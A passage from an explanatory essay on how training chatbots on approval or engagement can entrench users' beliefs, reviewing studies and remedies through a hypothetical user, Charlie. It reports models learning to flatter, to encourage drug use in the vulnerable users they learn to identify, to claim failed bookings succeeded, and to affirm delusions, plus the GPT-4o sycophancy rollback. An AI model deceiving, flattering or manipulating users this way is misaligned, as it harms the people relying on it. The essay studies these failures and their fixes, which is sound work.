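| The friend is probably busy, so ring him | 0.5 | 60% | 1 |
| It could be either, so look again at how he signed off | 0 | 30% | 9 |

A chatbot trained on the January ratings tells Charlie what he used to believe. One trained to get a thumbs-up tells him to ring, and one trained to increase the number of messages leaves the question unsettled.

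In January, the ratings and the thumbs-up would have favoured the same reply, because Charlie would have approved of hearing that his friend was pulling away. Training for engagement would have favoured it too if the news had upset him enough to keep him typing until midnight. In severe cases, agreement and engagement seem to go together. According to the review *Characterizing the spiral*, the study of 19 users' chat logs described earlier (*Characterizing delusional spirals*) found that conversations tended to continue when the chatbot endorsed a delusion, though this is only a correlation.

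Training for engagement can also unsettle a belief that training on the user's initial preferences would preserve. Suppose that in January Charlie is so sure about his friend that he has little left to discuss. A chatbot trained on his ratings confirms his view in a sentence. A chatbot trained to increase the number of messages keeps him talking by mentioning that the friend liked his photo on Sunday, then asking the next evening why the friend didn't comment on it. Charlie becomes less certain, but not because he has learned anything about his friend. He might instead become convinced that he can't understand people without the chatbot's help.

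Entrenchment can also happen without a commercial motive. If a charity ran the chatbot for free, kept no records of use and trained it on Charlie's January ratings, the chatbot would still tell him in June that his friend was pulling away.

### Why longer use can mean less benefit

Companies that measure engagement usually assume that people use a product more because they like it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this assumption can mislead even a company that only wants to make its users happy. They compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

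In this model, a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. After each item, the impulsive self continues to the next with probability $p$, without stopping to think. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. While it is interested, the reflective self gets an average value of $\bar v$ from each item, and it stays interested after each item with probability $q$. For each item, the user also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

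The reflective self wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and the impulsive self adds another $p/(1-p)$. If the user visits at all, the expected session length $T$ and the net value to the reflective self $S$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The reflective self stays away if a visit would leave it worse off on average. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's "moreishness". The table shows the results for $\bar v = 1.5$ and $W = 1$.

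| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A company that saw sessions grow from 10 items to 14 couldn't tell from this alone whether its users were better or worse off. If it kept making the content more moreish, engagement would rise steadily until users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, the content with the most engagement gives the user no net value.

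But moreish content isn't always bad, because what appeals to the impulsive self can also please the reflective one. Suppose $\bar v$ rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in $p$. The user then does best at $p = 0.5$, with sessions of 11 items and a net value of 6. Engagement keeps growing until $p$ is about 0.9, when sessions last nearly 19 items and the net value has fallen to zero.

A chatbot that ended every reply with a tempting question would probably have a higher $p$, while one with more useful answers would have a higher $\bar v$ or $q$. The model doesn't include beliefs, so it can't show which ones would become entrenched. It also assumes that the reflective self can accurately judge what a visit is worth. If Charlie wrongly came to believe his nightly conversations were helping him, he might not quit when the model predicts he would.

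Behaviour can still reveal things that people find hard to put into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an AI that had people's past choices with one that had their stated wishes. The AI with past choices matched preferences better for 46% of people, and the AI with stated wishes did for 28%. But matching people's choices helps them only if they chose what they wanted, and a guest who finishes a bowl of chips may not have wanted to.

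### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the gap between engagement and stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets the site's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting a post or lingering on it. Users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

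| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking, compared with newest first (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| How users felt about the other side | −0.17 |
| How users felt about their own side | +0.08 |
| How much users wanted such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| How much users wanted such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

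Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall but liked its political tweets less than the newest ones. In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site, so the gap between engagement and stated preferences was clearest for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then tested what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by users' answers instead. For each user, they selected the ten tweets the user most wanted from the roughly 20 collected. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those Twitter's algorithm chose. However, nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The selected tweets were less hostile towards the user's own side but about as hostile towards the other side.

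A feed based on stated preferences could therefore reinforce users' beliefs more than an engagement-based one. The engagement-based feed showed people more tweets from their opponents, though many were hostile and might not have changed anyone's mind. This part of the study was exploratory. The stated-preference feed had only about 20 tweets to draw from, half of them picked for engagement, and few of those may have been civil tweets from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, the feed no longer showed users more of their own side.

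The study covered one moment, so it can't show whether either ranking changes beliefs over time. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

Chai is an app on which people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how they trained the app's reward models on users' behaviour, without paying anybody to rate answers. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user sent another message after it. They later required two more messages. For another reward model, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed the button to get a different one.

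The app used best-of-$n$ sampling, sending the highest-scoring of four replies at each turn. Over 30 days, Irvine and colleagues compared groups of at least 10,000 new users each. The table shows the change relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
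| The user won't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The method that predicted whether people would continue a conversation lengthened conversations the most but did the least to bring users back. So engagement isn't a single target, and a company that wants users to return next month might train a different chatbot from one that wants longer conversations. In other experiments, more training data lengthened conversations by over 50%, and the largest increase was about 70%.

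Approval was a weak guide to engagement. Chai's users gave four stars, the top score, to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. Training it to predict ratings of at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 9% or 10%, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than producing excellent ones.

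Irvine and colleagues did not measure beliefs or wellbeing. Users might have stayed longer because the characters told better stories, which would be good for people who wanted entertainment. The experiments also used a small language model from before ChatGPT-style assistants became common. Still, the experiments show that engagement can serve directly as a chatbot's reward, and that a small reward model is enough to increase it.

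### Learning which users to flatter

Thumbs-up ratings can also reward harmful replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users in four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
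- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users weren't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion the user's question suggested, however extreme.

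The main experiments began with a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 that rarely behaved harmfully in most of the settings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of further training. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Few people would reward a therapist for encouraging their drug use, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of therapy users who rewarded the model for doing so. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions. It encouraged their drug use and responded properly to almost everyone else.

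A made-up example shows how easily a developer could miss this. Suppose the vulnerable 2% of users give a thumbs-up to 90% of harmful replies and 30% of careful ones, while everyone else approves of 20% of harmful replies and 80% of careful ones. A chatbot that gives everyone careful replies has an average approval of 79.0%. Giving harmful replies to only the vulnerable users raises it to 80.2%. The developer sees a slightly more popular chatbot, and someone who tests it as an ordinary user finds nothing wrong.

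Standard tests didn't show much wrong either. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, and when only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the differences from the original model disappeared.

Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. This didn't help much, even at 75% of the data, although it improved scores on the standard tests. They also had another language model remove conversations it flagged as harmful before each round of training. That often reduced bad behaviour, but in the booking setting the trained model switched from lying about bookings to discouraging people from making them, which is harder to detect.

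The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour, so these results can't show how many real users would do so. The conversations were also only one or two turns long. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce much more harm.

A model can target vulnerable users only if it can tell who they are. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) looked at what happens when that is difficult. The training mixed simulated users who wanted validation with others who wanted to reflect on or analyse a problem, and their opening messages gave only weak clues to which kind of user each was. Endorsement of the users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 0.71 to 0.92 over the training conversations, according to a judge model. When the training included no validation-seeking users, the model's endorsement hardly changed.

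Together, these experiments suggest that removing an assistant's notes on its users could spread flattery more evenly instead of getting rid of it. If Charlie's chatbot had notes showing that he likes reassurance, it could learn to agree with him and still question his sister, whereas without notes it might learn to agree with them both.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how approval can affect both a product's training and the decision to release it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes the update's changes, including the new thumbs-up signal, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

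OpenAI then tested the update on a small number of users. Such tests measure ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, and the results suggested that people liked the new model. The company's standard evaluations also looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite these doubts because users had responded well.

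The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The updated model had flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

This failure came mainly from training and testing for momentary approval. OpenAI doesn't mention rewarding longer sessions or more return visits, though it did measure patterns of use before release. A company can therefore select a more engaging model without training for engagement, as the simulations by Krueger and colleagues suggested.

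OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period should help if people come to dislike the flattery, but it would help less if someone like Charlie stayed satisfied because the chatbot had kept him from questioning his belief.

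### Liking an answer and learning from it

People may not like the answers that help them most. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge whether 40 factual claims were true. For each claim, participants could ask for advice written in one of eight styles. The advice raised average accuracy from 56% to 72%.

The most popular style surrounded the relevant fact with related but distracting details, and it didn't significantly improve accuracy. The largest gains came from simply stating the key evidence and from explaining it step by step, but people ranked both styles around the middle. Advice with deliberate absurdities, such as a baseball player who had played underwater ping-pong, raised accuracy by 18 percentage points, though people didn't rank it highly. People disliked advice in the form of probing questions, and it didn't make them more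 accurate.

Users' confidence rose with all eight styles, including those that didn't improve accuracy. A company that measured success by users' confidence would have counted them all as successes.

This was a small exploratory study. Each style was tested on a different set of five claims, so the claims could account for some of the differences between styles. The participants also wanted to finish quickly, which may be why they disliked questions. Charlie might welcome a question about his friend more than the participants welcomed one about who founded a shoe company.

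Ratings can mislead in other ways. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews evidence that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are, and that models trained to imitate human judgements favour longer answers. Asking people what they want from an assistant doesn't fully solve this. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that people may say they want accuracy and still prefer validation when they use one.

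### How much agreement the market rewards

Several experiments described earlier support the claim that companies profit from agreement. People tended to prefer agreeable chatbots to critical ones, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that most chose a sycophantic chatbot when a neutral one was available. Fortune (2026) reported Cheng and colleagues' results as a sign that developers may have little incentive to change.

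But people don't seem to want ever more sycophancy. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, extra sycophancy made a chatbot slightly less popular. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people chose which AI adviser to consult about a dilemma. They picked one that shared their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time, one that shared both 31% of the time, and one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. Many people apparently want a second opinion from an adviser with similar values. However, the study measured which adviser people chose to ask, and they might feel differently after hearing the answer.

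Companies can also make an answer more appealing without changing its conclusion, so they don't have to tell Charlie that he is right to avoid annoying him. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, people rated comments before and after a rewrite that made the comments more receptive to the other person's view but kept the same judgement. The rewrite raised the quality ratings of human-written comments by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. For answers written by language models, which were already much more receptive, the gain was only 0.13 points.

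The market therefore probably rewards some agreement, up to a point that depends on the user and the task. Someone who uses an assistant to write software soon discovers whether the code works, and has a good reason to switch assistants if it doesn't. But Charlie may never find out whether the advice about his friend was right. Even if he dislikes gushing praise, he may still like enough agreement to entrench his belief, so the limit on demand for agreement only partly protects him.

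### Advertising, companions and the law

The main assistant companies say they don't aim to maximise the time people spend with their products. In August 2025, OpenAI said it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do, but that it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. When it announced plans for advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said ads would not influence answers and that it did not optimise for time spent. In February 2026, Anthropic said Claude would remain free of ads. Its constitution for Claude says the model should be engaging only in the way a trusted person is, so that people return because they get real value from it and not out of compulsion. These are statements of intent, and outsiders can't check which measures the companies use to decide whether to release a new version.

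Advertising gives a company a reason to care how much people use a free assistant, since more conversations mean more chances to show ads. It can also give the company a reason to change what people believe about a product. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested this kind of persuasion on 2,012 people who were choosing a book. Persuasion didn't reduce their confidence that the book they had picked suited them, so a company that checked only for dissatisfied customers could miss the influence. This problem differs from entrenchment because an advertiser may want to replace a customer's existing preference.

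Companies that make AI companions sell a relationship, so time spent with the chatbot can look like success. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. This matters for beliefs because friends and relatives are often the people who would question what a user believes. However, lonely people may also be more likely to use companions in the first place. Li and colleagues cite research in which people felt less lonely just after using one, so the same product might comfort users in the short term and still reduce their contact with other people over time.

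Some state laws address parts of this problem. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also requires them to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An early draft would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other encouragement to use the product more, but legislators dropped that requirement. New York requires companion products to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human.

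The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it can apply even when a company didn't intend to manipulate anyone. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to substantially distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. A chatbot that learned to encourage drug use among its most gullible users might well break these rules. The rules would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that agreed with Charlie every evening, because someone would have to show that agreeing was a manipulative technique and that losing touch with a friend was a significant harm.

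## Training methods and rules that leave room for a change of mind

The company behind Charlie's chatbot can act before a court decides whether agreeing with him counts as manipulation. It could lower the score for agreement, ask people for ratings later, or stop giving the chatbot credit for rewards it earns by changing someone's mind. It could also write better instructions and let Charlie control what the chatbot remembers. Researchers have tested most of these remedies only in simulations or on small groups, and most are open to the complaint that a company is deciding what is good for its users.

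### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues, whose covariance theorem shows when training increases agreement with false beliefs, also derive the smallest correction that would prevent the increase. Of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, they pick the one closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would produce. A developer can obtain it by training as usual on a corrected score:

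$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{s}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

$A$ is 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. As before, $s$ is the optimisation strength, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{sr}$ over agreeing answers and over corrections, respectively. The penalty $\lambda$ applies only to prompts that express a false belief, and it is zero if training without it wouldn't increase agreement.

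In the earlier example of a model that agrees 40% of the time before training, where agreement scores 1 and correction scores 0, the penalty is exactly 1 at every strength. Both kinds of answer then score the same, so the model still agrees 40% of the time after training. Without the penalty, training at a strength of 2 would raise that to 83%. In the example where 1% of corrections score 3, the penalty is about 0.83 at a strength of 1 but zero at a strength of 3, because stronger training already makes those excellent corrections much more common. A developer who changes the strength therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

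The correction stops agreement from rising but leaves it at 40%. It also lowers the score of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so when the model agrees, it still tends to give the most flattering version. The correction also requires someone to label the false beliefs, which is feasible for common misconceptions but not for Charlie's belief about his friend.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement steady. Agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Suppose the starting model agrees 40% of the time on two equally common kinds of question, and the reward model scores agreement 2 points higher than disagreement on the first kind and scores them equally on the second. At a strength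 of 1, a single penalty of about 1.1 keeps the average at 40%, but agreement rises to 62% on the first kind and falls to 18% on the second.

Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their correction. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a system picked the highest-scoring of several answers, and subtracting an agreement signal from the score reduced sycophancy. Agreement is hard to detect, because a reply can support Charlie's view just by dwelling on the friend's curt messages. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

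A developer who couldn't tell true beliefs from false ones might penalise all agreement, but accepting what a user says is often right. Someone whose mother has just died doesn't need an assistant to question it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) scored how well models intervened to keep users safe in conversations with distressed users and with deluded ones. Once a model had accepted the user's premises for at least four turns in a row, its average score was 0.60 with distressed users and 0.24 with deluded ones. These are correlations, but they suggest that penalising all agreement could make an assistant worse for people in distress.

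### Rating an answer after seeing the result

Charlie's rating tonight depends on how he expects things to turn out, and the chatbot can influence what he expects. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge. Write $U$ for how good an outcome is for the user, $b$ for what the user believes about the world after the conversation, and $P$ for the forecast of a separate world model that hasn't seen the conversation. The two kinds of rating are then roughly

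$$\text{immediate} = \mathbb{E}_{b}[U], \qquad \text{hindsight} = \mathbb{E}_{P}[U].$$

A reply that leads the user to act more wisely can raise both the user's immediate rating and a rating based on a forecast of the outcome. A reply that makes the user too optimistic can raise only the immediate rating, because the forecast isn't based on what the chatbot wrote. Even a forecast with mistakes in it doesn't reward the chatbot for misleading the user.

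Suppose confronting his friend is worth 2 to Charlie if the friend is pulling away and −2 if he is just busy, while ringing for a chat is worth 0 or 1 respectively. A reply that agrees with Charlie makes him 90% sure his friend is pulling away, and he decides to confront him. A more careful reply leaves him 50% sure, and he decides to ring. The forecast chance that the friend is pulling away is 30%.

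| Reply | What Charlie does | Value by his own belief | Value by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with him | Confronts his friend | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Offers both explanations | Rings for a chat | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Training on immediate ratings would favour agreement, and training on hindsight would favour the careful reply.

Liang and colleagues compared immediate feedback with simulated hindsight in training assistants that advised on products, restaurants and courses. A language model played the customers and simulated the outcomes. In the shopping task, the assistant could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Under immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell. One assistant learned to tell a customer that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction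 and real value both rose.

Next, 200 people each shopped with one of the two trained assistants. "True utility" is −1 for buying an item that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
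|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants about equally right after the conversation, even though one was leading many of them to buy the wrong thing, so thumbs-up ratings would not have revealed the problem.

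The benefit for general sycophancy looks much smaller. On a separate benchmark where lower scores are better, the model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight.

A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and the customer's requirement doesn't change. Liang and colleagues' mathematics also treats the user's preferences as fixed. If a chatbot also changed what Charlie wanted from his friends, his judgement in hindsight would change too, and the method would have the same weakness as the final-reward objective, which ignores any objections the person had before their preferences changed. And if the world model's only information about the friend came from Charlie's own account, it might simulate a friend who really was pulling away.

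Delayed surveys would replace the simulation with real outcomes. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, want developers to measure regret, clarity and progress towards goals days or weeks after a conversation. Charlie would probably rate January's replies lower in March, once his friend has explained about work, than he did at the time. Developers have good reason to want such measurements, since Sharma and colleagues suspect that their preference model sometimes chose replies because people like them in the short term, even though those replies could distort a user's judgement.

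It is hard to tell which replies affected a user's survey answer. If Charlie receives 300 replies in a month and answers one survey, the developer has one number for all 300, and his sister may have influenced his answer more than any of the replies did. People who have stopped using the product may not answer at all. Anderson and colleagues say that training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful, so if a developer mixed a few surveys with millions of thumbs-up ratings, the ratings might still dominate. Surveys could be more useful for deciding whether to release a model, since that requires only an average across many users.

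### Rewards earned through a changed mind

Farquhar and colleagues leave the ratings as they are and try to remove the benefit of influencing the user. They call part of the world delicate if designers can't easily say what it ought to be like and deliberate influence could easily do harm. Someone's political beliefs are an example. A path-specific objective rewards a system only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To use one, a developer:

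1. chooses a default way for the system to act, such as asking a neutral question;
2. estimates how the user's beliefs would develop under that default;
3. scores each possible reply as if the beliefs would develop that way, whatever the reply would really do to them.

Suppose Charlie would give a thumbs-up tonight with probability 0.7 to an agreeing reply and 0.8 to a balanced one. After the agreeing reply, he would still be 80% sure of his belief in March, and the chatbot could agree again and get a thumbs-up with probability 0.8. After the balanced reply, he would be only 40% sure by March, and the best available reply would then get a thumbs-up with probability 0.6. Ordinary training over both conversations therefore favours agreeing tonight, with 1.5 expected thumbs-ups against 1.4. A path-specific objective instead scores March using the belief Charlie would have under the default.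 If he would also be 40% sure then, March counts as 0.6 whichever reply he gets tonight, and the balanced reply scores higher, with 1.4 against 1.3.

The path-specific objective doesn't stop the chatbot from agreeing when agreement gets immediate approval. If Charlie would approve of the agreeing reply tonight with probability 0.9, that reply would still score higher, by 1.5 to 1.4. The chatbot could then entrench his belief as a side effect, as can also happen with a frozen score.

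The frozen preference model described earlier is the simplest version, in which the developer assumes that the delicate part stays as it is. A developer can instead apply a rule for how beliefs usually drift, or simulate a default policy in full. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the full simulation slowing it slightly more, and they added less than 15% to the training time. They also left the recommender free to win users' loyalty through good recommendations, so a company could still try to keep its customers.

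A system trained this way can still respond when people change for other reasons. In the ice-cream example, the robot won't push a person off the short path, but if the person happens to fall into the river, it takes the short path. Charlie's chatbot could likewise respond to his new opinion after his friend explained himself.

The estimates are hard to check. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure a path-specific effect without further assumptions, because the effect combines what one reply does to the rest of the world with the beliefs the user would have developed after a different reply. So the developer relies on a simulation of the user.

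The method also ignores good influence. If the chatbot showed Charlie convincing evidence that his friend was busy and he was happier for it, the objective wouldn't count the happiness that came from his changed belief. That would make it a poor way to train a tutor, since, as Carroll and colleagues point out, beneficial influence may be the main reason to have an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

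### Instructions in the conversation

Changing a model's instructions is quicker than retraining it, because the developer only adds text. Researchers can test the effect of new instructions with simulated users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) provides 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which a user's delusion gradually develops. A second language model scores whether the first model's replies confirm the delusion, enable harm or try to protect the user.

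A percentage reduction in such scores doesn't show how often a model still agrees. If new instructions cut agreement with simulated delusions by three-quarters, the rate could have fallen from 60% to 15% or from 4% to 1%.

An instruction can also lose its effect. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) simulated conversations between users with delusional claims and several models, mostly Claude Haiku 5.5. Telling a model to "be honest" at the fourth turn made it dispute the claims, but within a few turns it was affirming them again. The model could criticise the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them outside the conversation, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the reversal.

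Luthra suspects, but hasn't tested, that the model is continuing the pattern of its own earlier agreement, and that one correction is too brief to outweigh that pattern. If so, an instruction given before the first message should work better than one given after an hour of flattery. The samples were small, and none of this involved real users.

Tests of instructions may also give misleading results because researchers usually send messages to the model through a programming interface, not through the app that people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5 and found large differences. An app can add its own instructions and stored notes, so a developer should repeat any promising test in the app.

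Models can comfort people without confirming their beliefs, so such instructions need not make an assistant colder. In *Lost in Delusion*, the two proprietary models confirmed a delusion or enabled harm in less than 5% of the turns in which they comforted a deluded user, compared with 73% to 81% for open models.

### Written principles

Developers can also train a model on principles, so it doesn't need reminding in each conversation. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not flatter users, but it can let them rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, for example, Claude can give it while helping the person find support elsewhere. The constitution also describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, so a model that lectured Charlie about his friendships would violate it too.

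In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to help users rather than flatter them or always agree. It also said that the facts in an answer shouldn't change with the phrasing of the question, and that a model may sympathise with the reasons for a user's opinion but shouldn't change its own position just to agree. This is close to the earlier test for entrenchment, based on how an assistant treats someone who believes the opposite.

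A principle helps only if the model follows it in situations that the training didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models themselves then almost stopped misbehaving on a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that resembled the test also improved the scores, but separate audits showed no improvement. So teaching a model to reason about what is right may carry over to new situations better than drilling it on examples.

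In the *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) from Anthropic, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training as a whole "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. A model could therefore learn not to flatter people about their business plans but still tell Charlie what he wants to hear about his friend.

### What users can control

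Charlie could delete the note that his assistant saved in January, if he remembered it was there. A product could also let saved opinions weaken over time. In the earlier example, the note made 88% of June's replies treat the friend's silence as rejection, when an even split would have been better. If the note's influence halved every two months, it would have about 18% of its original strength by June, and 59% of replies would treat the silence as rejection.

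If every note faded like this, so would Alice's rule against unhealthy food and a blind user's note about her screen reader. A product could keep rules and accessibility needs until the user cancels them, and let only opinions expire. It could also store each opinion with its date and how confident the user was. "In January, Charlie suspected that his friend was pulling away" is less likely to mislead a model in June than "Charlie's friend is pulling away".

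*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work by Dubois and colleagues in which phrasing something as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed how sycophantic the models appeared. Charlie could ask what a three-day silence might mean without saying what he thinks it means.

Asking "are you sure?" is a poor check. In another experiment cited there, Laban and colleagues found that the question made models change an average of 46% of their answers across ten models and seven tasks. So if the chatbot backs down when Charlie challenges it, he has learned little about his friend. Luthra's results suggest that pasting the claim into a new conversation is a better check, because the model has no earlier agreement to continue.

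Charlie can also ask for the opposing case. *AI Might Actually Change Minds About Conspiracy Theories* reports that in Costello and colleagues' 2024 study, belief in conspiracy theories fell by an average of 20% after three rounds of dialogue, and the drop lasted at least two months. A chatbot that argues on request will do so even for the wrong side, so asking is most useful when the answer includes something Charlie can check, such as a work deadline his friend mentioned in December.

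All these controls depend on the user suspecting a problem, and in simulations by Chandra and colleagues, even users who knew about the flattery weren't fully protected.

### Whose judgement counts

Many people would object that these remedies are paternalistic. Charlie asked for an opinion, liked the answer and came back. If the company decides that he needs less agreement, it replaces his judgement with its own. It has never met his friend, it has commercial interests, and it would be making the same decision for millions of people whose lives it knows even less about. Its staff may also mistake their own politics or manners for balance.

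The objection applies to some of the remedies more than others.

| Remedy | What the developer decides | What the user still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement penalty | Which beliefs are false | What to do about a correction |
| Hindsight training | How to simulate the outcomes | How good an outcome is, if real users do the rating |
| Path-specific objective | Which beliefs the assistant shouldn't gain by changing | What to believe |
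| Instructions and principles | How readily the assistant disagrees | Whether to ask it to behave differently |
| Expiring notes | How long an opinion lasts by default | Whether to keep it |

The agreement penalty carries the greatest risk of letting the developer steer users' beliefs, because the developer has to list which beliefs are false. Few people would mind if the list covered the shape of the Earth, but a list that covered religion or politics would give one company a great deal of influence over what people hear. A path-specific objective carries the least risk, since it is meant to give the assistant no incentive to steer the user.

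Most of the remedies don't override what Charlie asked for. He asked what his friend's silence meant, and he didn't ask the chatbot to agree with him regardless of the truth. A chatbot that answers from the evidence is doing what he wanted, just as a doctor who reports an unwelcome test result isn't overruling the patient. In Batista and Griffiths's study, people who saw number triples from a random list found the hidden rule five times as often as people who used an ordinary chatbot, and the list didn't go against anyone's wishes.

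The company can't avoid deciding which of Charlie's opinions to count, either. If it trains on instant ratings, it chooses the opinion he holds at midnight over the one he will hold in March.

This reply works better for beliefs than for choices. Once Alice's assistant has told her accurately what is in the burger, refusing the order would be paternalistic unless her earlier rule permitted it. The reply also doesn't cover people who really want comfort and say so, such as a widow who asks for help remembering her husband fondly rather than for a balanced assessment of him.

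Anderson and colleagues try to meet the objection by letting users choose. They want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode designed for long-term wellbeing. Users would also pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues warn that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist, and note that users have complained both when assistants flattered them and when assistants became cold.

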